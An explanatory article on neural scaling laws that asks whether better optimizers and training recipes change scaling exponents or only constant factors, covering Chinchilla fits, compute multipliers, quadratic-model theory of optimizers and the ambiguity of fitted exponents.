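# Do better optimizers and training recipes change scaling exponents or only constant factors?

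## Scaling exponents, constant factors and compute multipliers

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. For a language model, those resources are its parameters (N, the adjustable numbers inside the network), its training tokens (D, the words and word fragments it learns from) and its training compute (C, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP). The error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in text it did not see in training. The loss is expressed in nats per token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

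Loss falls with compute along a curve close to a power law. Developers can reduce loss further by using more compute or by improving the recipe, which includes the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the schedule for its step size, and the rules for choosing the other settings. Researchers disagree about how a better recipe changes the curve. If it only shifts the curve, it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If it makes the curve steeper, the fraction saved grows with scale, so small experiments understate the saving in large runs.

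Loss is a narrow measure because it describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. More compute could explain the faster decline, as could a shifted or steeper curve of loss against compute. A plot of loss against release date cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not show compute.

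### The Chinchilla form

The formula that most of this research starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because the text itself is unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, where a is the scaling exponent in parameters and b the scaling exponent in data.

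Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass uses about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this approximation agreed with a full operation count to within about 10 percent for the models they compared.

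The form is named after Chinchilla, the model built to test it. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. For these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 nats. The last two terms are the reducible part, about an eighth of the total, and what follows concerns only that part.

### The compute-optimal curve

For a fixed budget the two penalties compete. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split:

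a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

So at the optimum the size penalty and the data penalty stand in the fixed ratio b to a, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best number of tokens as C^(a/(a+b)). Now put that N back into A/N^a. The size penalty falls as C to the power −ab/(a+b), and the data penalty, being a fixed multiple of it, falls at the same rate. The compute-optimal loss is therefore again a power law above a floor:

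L(C) = E + k · C^(−g), with g = ab/(a + b)

Here g is the scaling exponent in compute and k is the constant factor, which absorbs A, B and the 6. The exponent g is smaller than both a and b because extra compute has to cover growth in both parameters and tokens. With the published values, g is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

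In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding b to two digits had added to the error. Their corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which puts g at about 0.178 and lowers the compute needed to halve the reducible loss to about 49 times the starting amount. For Chinchilla itself, the original and corrected fits nearly agree on the total loss, at 1.94 and 1.97 nats, but they put the reducible loss at 0.25 and 0.16. The exponents changed even though the training recipe did not, which suggests that they are hard to estimate. The formula also has limits that better fitting may not remove. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions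 get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens.

Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better. The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, got the same ratio with three ways of counting the original models' parameters. Researchers often state the length of a training run as a Chinchilla ratio, its tokens per parameter divided by this optimum, so a ratio of 10 means about 200 tokens per parameter.

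### What a recipe can change

The curve L(C) has three parameters, E, k and g, and a new recipe could in principle change any of them. When reducible loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line. A smaller k lowers the line, and a larger g makes it steeper. A change in E instead changes the amount that must be subtracted from the loss to get a straight line.

Theory for simpler cases (two-layer networks for the size penalty, the known limits of gradient methods for the data penalty) suggested values of one half for the exponents, and Hoffmann and colleagues remarked that future models and training approaches should try to raise a and b. If both reached one half, g would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute rather than 90. A modest increase in one exponent raises g by less than the increase itself. For example, raising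 b from 0.28 to 0.30, with a unchanged, raises g only from 0.154 to 0.159.

A better optimizer should not change the irreducible loss, E, which is a property of the test text for a given tokenizer and context length. A new tokenizer or a longer context can change it. In practice, though, E is estimated by fitting, and an error in the estimate bends the line, which looks like a change in slope.

### The compute multiplier

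A loss difference such as 0.02 nats is hard to interpret in practical terms, so researchers convert it into compute. The compute multiplier M is the compute the old recipe needs to match the new recipe's loss, divided by the compute the new recipe used. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the same quantity as the compute-equivalent gain and uses it as a common unit for improvements measured on benchmarks with different scales.

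Suppose the old recipe follows k · C^(−g) above the floor E, and the new one follows k′ · C^(−g′) above the same floor. A developer spends C on the new recipe. The old recipe reaches the same loss at some compute X for which

k · X^(−g) = k′ · C^(−g′)

Solving for X and dividing by C gives

M(C) = X/C = (k/k′)^(1/g) · C^(g′/g − 1)

If the exponents match, the last term disappears and M is the same at every scale. M can still be sizeable, because the power 1/g is about 6.5, which magnifies small differences. For example, a recipe that lowers k by 5 percent has a compute multiplier of 1.4. If g′ exceeds g, M grows as a power of compute. If g′ is smaller, M shrinks as compute increases and eventually drops below 1, at which point the new recipe is worse than the old one.

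An increase in g from 0.15 to 0.16 is small by the standard of the two Chinchilla fits. It makes the power g′/g − 1 equal to 0.067, so M grows by a factor of about 1.17 with each tenfold increase in compute. Over six such increases, roughly the gap in compute between an academic experiment and a frontier run, M grows by a factor of 2.5.

The table shows this calculation for four invented recipes. In each case, the old recipe has g = 0.15 and a reducible loss of 0.9 nats at 10^20 FLOP.

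| Change to the old recipe | M at 10^20 FLOP | M at 10^23 FLOP | M at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller constant factor, same exponent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Exponent 0.16, no advantage at 10^20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Exponent 0.14, advantage of 1.4 at 10^20 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Irreducible loss lower by 0.01 nats | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.85 |

An experimenter limited to 10^20 FLOP would choose the recipe with an exponent of 0.14 over the one with 0.16. The last row follows a different formula. When E drops by an amount d and nothing else changes, M equals (1 − d/R)^(−1/g), where R is the reducible loss at that budget. As R shrinks towards d, the multiplier goes to infinity, because no amount of compute can bring the old recipe's loss below its irreducible loss, E. Over a few orders of magnitude of compute, such a curve looks much like the result of an improved exponent.

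Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, measured both flat and growing multipliers. They tuned several variants of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and compared each with an ordinary one. A deeper, narrower shape had a flat multiplier of about 1.08. The multiplier of a variant that normalizes the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal grew from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25 at 10^20. By the formula, that rise corresponds to an exponent only about 2.4 percent larger than the ordinary transformer's. A difference that small is barely visible when the two loss curves are plotted, but it is clear in a plot of the multiplier.

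*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also treats the gain as a function of compute, but its C is the compute of the old recipe. Chen and colleagues plot their gain the same way. With this convention, the power is 1 − g/g′ instead of g′/g − 1. For exponents of 0.15 and 0.16, the gain then grows by a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.17 for each tenfold increase in compute. The difference is small unless the exponents are far apart.

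A scale-dependent innovation is an improvement whose multiplier changes with compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. In the example, the gain is 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25 FLOP. If this difference came only from a change in exponent, g would have to rise by about 11 percent, for example from 0.154 to 0.171.

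### Optimizers and the value of a token

An optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to update a model's parameters. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how the loss on the latest batch of text changes as that parameter changes. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. At each step, it divides the first average by the square root of the second, multiplies the result by a learning rate, and subtracts it from the parameter. It also shrinks the parameter slightly towards zero at each step.

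In the Chinchilla form the natural place for an optimizer to act is the data penalty, which reflects how far training got in a finite number of steps. The simplest model of a better optimizer is that each token now does the work of r tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(rD)^b

The token multiplier r is how many times as many tokens the old recipe needs to match the new one's loss at the same model size. Papers often report it as a "speedup". Under this model, r also equals the compute multiplier M exactly, at every scale and for any values of a and b. A run of the new recipe with N parameters and D tokens uses 6ND FLOPs. The old recipe reaches the same loss with N parameters and rD tokens, which uses 6NrD FLOPs, or r times as much compute. This holds for every split of compute between parameters and tokens, including the best one, so the new recipe's lowest loss at compute C equals the old recipe's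 lowest loss at compute rC.

The best split of compute between model size and training tokens does change. With r = 1.4, the optimum moves from 20 tokens per parameter to about 14, because tokens have become more productive and a larger share of the compute should go to model size.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this model by giving each optimizer one factor that multiplies its tokens and another that multiplies its parameters, both relative to AdamW. The compute multiplier is the product of the two factors. All optimizers share the exponents a and b because separate fits for each optimizer proved unstable. The law can therefore measure constant-factor differences between optimizers, but it cannot detect whether an optimizer changes the exponents.

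The parameter factor also makes the size of a "speedup" depend on how it is measured. Suppose a new recipe makes each parameter worth 1.2 parameters under the old recipe but doesn't change the value of a token. Its compute multiplier is 1.2 everywhere. But with the published Chinchilla values and a model of 70 billion parameters, its token multiplier is 1.12 at 20 tokens per parameter and 1.24 at 200. It rises because the old recipe needs extra data to make up for its smaller effective model size, and each extra token helps less in a longer run. A speedup that grows with the length of training at fixed model size is therefore not by itself evidence of a better exponent.

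A real change in the exponent requires r to depend on scale. If r grew as D^0.1, or by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in tokens, the data penalty would fall as D^-0.308 instead of D^-0.28, and g would rise from 0.154 to 0.162.

Compute multipliers are also used to define effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run times the multiplier of its recipe, relative to a stated reference recipe. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This lets analysts combine gains from hardware and ideas in a single measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it to estimate that GPT-4's training took 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2's. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate it from effective parameters and effective data, and assume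 that each grows exponentially with the calendar year. Progress in their main model is thus a series of constant factors, though they note that it could also come through changed exponents, and they tried models that allow for this. If exponents do change, a recipe's multiplier varies with the compute budget, and forecasts that apply a multiplier from one scale to another will be wrong.

### The finding of 2017

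The belief that recipes change only the constant factor is older than the Chinchilla form. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research used roughly 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into shards of increasing size, searched for the best model for each shard, and plotted its error against the amount of data.

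The curves were power laws, and their slopes hardly depended on the model. Word-level language models with two quite different recurrent architectures (networks that read text one step at a time) had data exponents within 1 percent of 0.0656. Making one of them deeper raised its error by about 1.5 percent but did not change its slope. Two speech recognizers with different designs shared an exponent of 0.299.

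The group also compared optimizers on models that predict characters. Stochastic gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to all parameters, gave an exponent of 0.0936. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, gave 0.0954, and its error curve was about 5 percent lower. With exponents this small, reducing the error by 5 percent through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimizers shift the error without affecting the exponent, and wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed it. They added that finding a way to improve the exponent would bring immense gains for language modeling.

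Their exponents describe how loss falls with dataset size rather than compute. They apply to the whole loss, with no floor subtracted, and the shards spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The best models under Adam were 8 to 11 times larger than those under gradient descent, and their size grew faster with dataset size D, as D^0.92 against D^0.78. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, the exponents in compute are about 0.050 for Adam and 0.053 for gradient descent, so Adam, which had the lower loss at a given dataset size, would have had the slightly shallower curve in compute. The gaps between the two optimizers' exponents, in data and in compute, are both too small to be conclusive. Still, the conclusion became widely accepted, and nine years later Chen and colleagues described it as conventional wisdom that changes to the architecture affect only the constants, before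 reporting architectures that affect more than the constants.

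## Why an optimizer can change the exponent in solvable models

Hestness and colleagues found no optimizer that changed an exponent, but a better optimizer does change it in some models simple enough to solve on paper. These models replace a network's loss with a quadratic one, which gives an exact formula for the loss after any number of steps. The formula shows what an optimizer must do to improve the exponent and why many improvements change only the constant factor.

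### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

A quadratic loss is a bowl in many dimensions. Along each axis of the bowl the loss is a parabola, and the total is the sum of these parabolas:

L = L* + ½ · (h₁e₁² + h₂e₂² + h₃e₃² + …)

L* is the lowest possible loss, e_i is the distance from the minimum along direction i, and h_i is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises in that direction. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient by a step size s. The gradient along direction i is h_i · e_i, so each step multiplies e_i by (1 − s·h_i). After t steps, direction i still contributes

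½ · h_i · e_i² · (1 − s·h_i)^(2t)

where e_i is now the distance at the start. All directions share one step size, and it cannot exceed 2/h₁, or the error in the steepest direction would grow. With s = 1/h₁, a direction with a thousandth of the steepest curvature loses only 0.1 percent of its error per step.

The error in any one direction shrinks exponentially. The power law appears only in the sum. Suppose the curvatures fall as i^(−p) and the squared starting distances as i^(−q). Direction i then starts with a loss proportional to i^(−(p+q)), and gradient descent needs about i^p steps to remove most of it. After t steps it has dealt with roughly the first t^(1/p) directions and has barely begun on the others. The loss that remains is the starting loss of those other directions. Adding it up gives a total proportional to

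t^(−w), with w = 1 + (q − 1)/p

*On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization* (Bach, 2025) derives this limit exactly, including the constant in front. The exponents need only satisfy p + q > 1, so that the starting loss is finite. For example, p = 1.25 and q = 0.1 give w = 0.28, equal to the data exponent b in the published Chinchilla fit.

Several changes to the method do not change the exponent w. In Bach's formula the step size appears only multiplied by t, so doubling it is equivalent to doubling the number of steps, a token multiplier of 2 at every scale. Averaging the parameters over the whole run keeps the exponent at w as long as w is below 2. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, also has exponent w when the inputs are Gaussian and the targets contain no noise, although it needs a smaller step size.

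### Adding model size

Volkova and colleagues extend this calculation to models of limited size. A model with N parameters can move only along the first N directions. The loss in all the other directions is the approximation error, which no amount of training removes. The loss that training has not yet removed from the first N directions is the optimization error. With the same power laws as before, the total is

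L = L* + c₁/N^(pw) + c₂/t^w

If the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps, this is the Chinchilla form with a = pw and b = w. For p = 1.25 and q = 0.1, a is 0.35, close to the 0.34 in the published fit. This match is not evidence for the model, because two free parameters can reproduce any two positive exponents.

The second power law lasts only while t is well below N^p. Once t is around N^p, gradient descent has reached even the flattest of the N directions, and the optimization error falls exponentially from then on. The approximation error is the same for every optimizer confined to those directions, so in this model an optimizer can change the data exponent b but not the parameter exponent a.

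### Momentum that keeps growing

Accelerated gradient descent, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, first repeats a fraction of its previous movement at each step, then computes the gradient at the point it reaches. In the version that Bach analyzes, the fraction at step t is 1 − 2/(t+1), so it approaches 1 as training goes on. With this choice, the error falls as t^(−2w) if w is below 1 and as t^(−(w+1)) if w is above 1.

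The doubling occurs because accelerated gradient descent reaches more directions in the same number of steps. Gradient descent needs a number of steps inversely proportional to a direction's curvature, while accelerated gradient descent needs only the square root of that number. After t steps, the accelerated method has reached about t^(2/p) directions instead of t^(1/p). However, it overshoots in those directions and oscillates around the minimum. When w is above 1, these slowly fading oscillations make up most of the remaining error, so the exponent is w + 1 instead of 2w.

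Volkova and colleagues give the accelerated exponent as w + 1 without this condition. The difference matters for exponents as small as those of language models. For w = 0.28, the accelerated exponent is 0.56 rather than 1.28. The gain would still be very large. With a still at 0.35, the compute exponent g would rise from 0.156 to 0.215, and the compute multiplier would grow by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.06 for the transformer variant with extra normalization that Chen and colleagues measured.

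The larger exponent requires momentum that keeps growing and gradients that are exact, and ordinary training has neither. A fixed momentum of 0.9, a common choice in practice, only makes the effective step about ten times as large, which is a constant-factor gain. When Bach adds random noise to each step, with the same spread across directions as in linear regression, the noise adds a constant amount to the loss of plain gradient descent. Under acceleration, the added loss grows as t^(1/p), because growing momentum accumulates noise along with progress. Language models train on small random batches, so their gradients are always noisy, and researchers who have built momentum schedules on this theory have had to deal with the accumulated noise.

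The theory also conflicts with the law that Volkova and colleagues fitted to language models, in which all optimizers share the same exponent b. To reconcile the two, they assume that the language model's data penalty is a power of the quadratic model's and set that power to b/w. Every optimizer then has exponent b, and w affects only its token factor. But this requires a different power for each optimizer even though all of them minimize the same loss, and nothing in the quadratic model justifies that. The derivation therefore explains why a single optimizer might follow the Chinchilla form, but not why two optimizers would share an exponent.

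### Preconditioning

An optimizer can also correct for unequal curvatures directly by using a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. The ideal preconditioner divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there, so the error shrinks by the same factor in every direction. The optimization error then falls exponentially, and soon only the approximation error is left. For a squared loss, this method is natural gradient descent.

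The ideal preconditioner has N² entries, far too many for a large network, so practical optimizers approximate it. AdamW rescales each parameter separately, which helps to the extent that the bowl's axes line up with individual parameters. Matrix-preconditioned optimizers work on the gradient of a whole weight matrix. Muon, for example, makes all the singular values of its update roughly equal, so the update is about equally strong in all its principal directions.

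Even a partial correction can change the exponent. If the preconditioner divides by the square root of the curvature, the rates fall as i^(−p/2) instead of i^(−p). Training then reaches t^(2/p) directions in t steps, and the exponent doubles to 2w, as it does under acceleration. More generally, dividing by the curvature to the power c, with c below 1, gives an exponent of w/(1 − c).

By contrast, a preconditioner that makes every slow direction ten times faster has a token multiplier of 10 and leaves the exponent at w. The exponent changes only if the speedup keeps increasing as training moves into flatter directions. If the speedup has an upper limit, the curve is steeper only until training reaches the directions where the limit applies, and after that the gain is a constant factor. In a short experiment, such a curve could easily look like one with a better exponent.

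### Word frequencies as curvatures

Text produces unequal curvatures because some words are far more common than others. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies the simplest language model in which this matters, one that predicts each word from the one before it using a single matrix of weights and a squared loss. The curvature for each word equals its frequency, so gradient descent learns what follows "the" long before it learns what follows a rare word.

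In the notation above, this model has q = 0, so w = 1 − 1/p. Under Zipf's law, p = 1, so w = 0. Each doubling of the number of gradient descent steps then removes the same share of the starting error, about 7 percent for a vocabulary of 32,000 words, so the error doesn't follow a power law. Reducing the error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes a number of steps proportional to V^(1−ε), where V is the vocabulary size.

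Kunstner and Bach compare gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. With a step size chosen for the length of the run, sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of the vocabulary size, V. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and an error of 10 percent, their formulas give roughly 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 200 for sign descent. When they ran both methods on word-pair statistics from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the number of steps grew with vocabulary size about as predicted.

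Which method is faster depends on the data. If word frequencies fell faster than Zipf's law, gradient descent would need a number of steps that did not depend on vocabulary size, while sign descent would still need about √V, so sign descent would be slower with a large vocabulary. The exponents also describe how the number of steps grows with vocabulary size, which developers do not increase in proportion to compute. On an ordinary scaling curve with a fixed vocabulary, much of sign descent's advantage under Zipf's law could look like a constant factor. The analysis also leaves out momentum and the noise from random batches.

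Gradient noise can favour sign-based methods. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes a model with fixed random features and finds that using just the sign of a noisy gradient gives a steeper compute-optimal curve than stochastic gradient descent, but only where noise is the bottleneck. In its simulations, Adam's exponents closely matched those derived for the sign method.

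The theory for Muon covers models that store associations between pairs of items in a matrix. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that Muon scales better than gradient descent in one such model. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) finds an advantage early in training. Muon's first update stores as many associations as stochastic gradient descent does in its first few steps, but both methods then improve by the same rule, so this head start would matter less in a longer run.

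### An experiment with random features

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured how preconditioning affects the exponent in model size. Their model passes each input through N randomly chosen features and learns only the weights that combine the features into a prediction. The target is a similar function with 100 features. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the variance of the i-th dimension falls as i^(−(1+s)), where s is the spectral exponent. A larger s makes the curvatures more unequal. They take s ≈ 1 as typical of natural language.

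The experiments covered five optimizers, six spectra and eight model sizes, with ten random seeds for each combination. The exponents come from power laws fitted to the five largest sizes, from 200 to 5,000 features. The AdamW proxy rescales each weight separately. The Muon proxy multiplies the gradient by the inverse square root of the features' full covariance matrix, and the natural gradient uses the inverse of that matrix. The table gives the model-size exponents for three of the spectra, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

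| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1.0 | s = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| Sign descent | 0.228 ± 0.081 | 0.079 ± 0.192 | −0.007 ± 0.163 |
| AdamW proxy | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
| Muon proxy | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

At s = 1.0, the exponent for natural gradient descent is 2.6 times that for gradient descent. The difference between the two exponents is 0.055 on the flattest spectrum, peaks at 0.214 for s = 1.5, and is 0.191 for s = 2.0. This broadly fits the theory, in which preconditioning helps more when curvatures are more unequal.

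The difference between the two exponents is entirely a result of unfinished training, so it isn't evidence that gradient descent makes worse use of a larger model. Ramani and Jain ran gradient descent for 2,000 steps at every model size, but computed the natural gradient's solution directly by linear algebra. The model is a linear regression with more training examples than weights, so it has a single best solution. With enough steps, gradient descent would reach that solution too, and its exponent would also be about 0.314.

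Their convergence check is consistent with this. At s = 1.0 and 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86 percent above the best achievable loss. If the two losses were nearly equal at 200 features, an excess that grows to 86 percent over a 25-fold increase in size would lower the exponent by 0.19, close to the measured difference of 0.196. The quadratic theory explains why the excess grows. If the curvatures follow the input variances, p is 2 at s = 1.0, and 2,000 steps are enough to converge along only a few dozen directions, whether the model has 200 features or 5,000. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from the limited number of steps, and they describe their curves as finite-budget scaling. The optimizers kept the same order when they repeated some runs with 5,000 input dimensions and with a different target, but these checks do not remove the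 problem of limited steps.

Real language models also stop training before they converge, so slow optimization hurts their performance. But developers train larger models for more steps, while these experiments held the number of steps fixed. A fairer test would choose the model size and the number of steps together for each compute budget and compare the resulting curves. The quadratic theory predicts that the slopes would still differ, but 0.118 and 0.314 do not measure that difference.

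The intervals for gradient descent and the AdamW proxy also overlap heavily at s = 1.0, so the data give little support for ranking one above the other, although a paired comparison might be more precise because every optimizer saw the same data. A straight line also fits the gradient descent results poorly. It accounts for 81 percent of the variation in log loss at s = 1.0 and only 25 percent at s = 2.0, compared with about 99 percent or more for the natural gradient. A fixed number of steps would produce a poor fit like this by flattening the curve as models grow.

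The Muon proxy is also more powerful than Muon because it uses the covariance of all the features, which Muon never computes. The model in this experiment trains a single vector of weights. For a vector, unlike a matrix, Muon's rule only rescales the gradient to a standard length without changing its direction, so Muon itself would have done no preconditioning.

### When the features are learned

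In all these regression models the features stay fixed, while a neural network changes its features as it trains. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a model of a two-layer linear network with an adjustable rate of feature learning. When that rate is zero, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−w), as in the quadratic model.

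The effect of learning features depends on how hard the task is. A task is hard in their sense if w is below 1. This happens when q is below 1, so that the squared starting distances e_i² add up to infinity. On a hard task, the useful features keep growing stronger during training, which speeds up further learning. If the loss falls as t^(−x), the speed of learning grows as t^(1−x), and t steps do the work of about t^(2−x) steps with fixed features. The loss must then also fall as t^(−w(2−x)). Setting the two exponents equal gives

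x = 2w/(1 + w)

For w = 0.28, learned features raise the time exponent to 0.44. For very small w, they nearly double the exponent. On easy tasks, where w is above 1, they can lower the loss by a constant factor but don't change the time exponent. They don't change the model-size exponent on easy or hard tasks. With p = 1.25 and w = 0.28, they raise the compute exponent g from 0.156 to 0.194. This increase is about two thirds of the one that acceleration gives with fixed features.

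Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks. Four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle matched the predicted exponents on both hard and easy tasks. Networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits also matched the predicted exponents. On a set of five million small synthetic images of animals and vehicles, the loss first followed the prediction and later fell faster, so the model leaves out some effects of feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues also argue that real datasets usually fall in the hard category.

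These results make it harder to apply the optimizer comparisons to language models. Ordinary gradient descent with learned features already provides some of the improvement that a preconditioner provides with fixed features, so the two gains may overlap. Bordelon and colleagues did not analyze adaptive or preconditioned optimizers. Ramani and Jain think the exponent advantage probably shrinks as models grow, possibly to zero, because feature learning increasingly provides the same benefit as the preconditioner. They propose this partly to explain benchmarks in which Muon's speedup over AdamW shrinks with model size, whereas a better exponent should make it grow.

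### Other explanations for the exponents

The formula for w assumes that the curvatures follow a power law, which in these models comes from the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. When they trained on progressively simpler versions of natural language, the exponents shifted steadily. So data affects the exponents, but perhaps not through a power-law spectrum.

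The squared loss is another simplification, since language models use the cross-entropy loss with softmax, a function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the strong nonlinearity of softmax makes the loss fall as the inverse one-third power of training time across a wide range of data and architectures. They think current language models share fixed exponents and that near-term improvements will come from the constant factors. The steady shift that Barkeshli and colleagues observed is hard to reconcile with exponents that barely depend on the data. If training time is proportional to tokens, Liu and Gore's one third corresponds to a data exponent b of 0.33, which lies between the original and the corrected Chinchilla fits.

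## How exponents are fitted, and why small differences are hard to establish

Theoretical arguments conflict on whether optimizers change the exponent, so researchers have to estimate it from training runs. They train models of increasing size (a scaling ladder), record the final loss of each run, and find the formula that best fits the losses. The estimated exponent is much less certain than the losses themselves.

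### The fitting procedure

The Chinchilla form has five unknowns: E, the constants A and B, and the exponents a and b. Given values for all five, the formula predicts a loss for each run. The usual fitting procedure compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squares differences below about 0.1 percent, but the penalty for larger ones grows only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. A program then adjusts the five values until the total penalty stops falling. The result depends on the starting values, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran the program from each of 4,500 starting points on a grid and kept the fit with the lowest penalty.

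In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show that this result is one of many that fit the data about equally well. For four published ladders, they searched for other coefficients that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the highest and lowest curves. Part of this gap comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had a penalty 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible one.

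Better optimization of the fit does not remove the problem. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that disagreed by a factor of 75, although both had penalties within 1 percent of the minimum. They proved the 1 percent bound with a search that divides the space of coefficients into boxes, calculates the smallest possible penalty in each, and discards boxes that cannot contain a better fit. These factors describe the most extreme acceptable curves, not typical errors, but they arise within a single recipe and are far larger than the factor of 1.5 or 2 that a better optimizer might save.

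### How the coefficients compensate for each other

In a series of models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, an increase of 0.05 in the exponent of the size penalty, A/N^a, can be largely offset by a larger A. The penalty then stays the same for a model in the middle of the range and changes by only about 8 percent at the ends. Small changes in the other terms can hide much of that difference.

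The irreducible loss, E, creates a larger ambiguity. The table shows two invented curves of loss against compute. The first has E = 1.69 and a compute exponent g of 0.154. The second has E = 1.79 and g = 0.167, and its constant is chosen so that the curves meet at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP.

| Training compute | Loss with E = 1.69, g = 0.154 | Loss with E = 1.79, g = 0.167 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.519 | 3.519 |
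| 10^19 FLOP | 2.973 | 2.966 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.590 | 2.590 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.908 | 1.961 |

Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP the curves are at most about 0.007 nats apart, although their exponents differ by 9 percent. At 10^24 FLOP they are 0.053 nats apart, and the second curve needs about nine times as much compute to match the first curve's loss. A higher estimate of E, the loss floor, goes with a higher exponent, because a curve closer to its floor has to approach it faster to fit the same points.

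The two Chinchilla fits differ in this way: the corrected one has a higher E, a higher data exponent and a constant B five times larger. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by refitting the formula to 4,000 random resamples of their 240 runs. The standard errors were 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent, which is about 6 percent of the exponent's value. So even 240 runs are not enough to determine a single recipe's exponents to within 5 percent.

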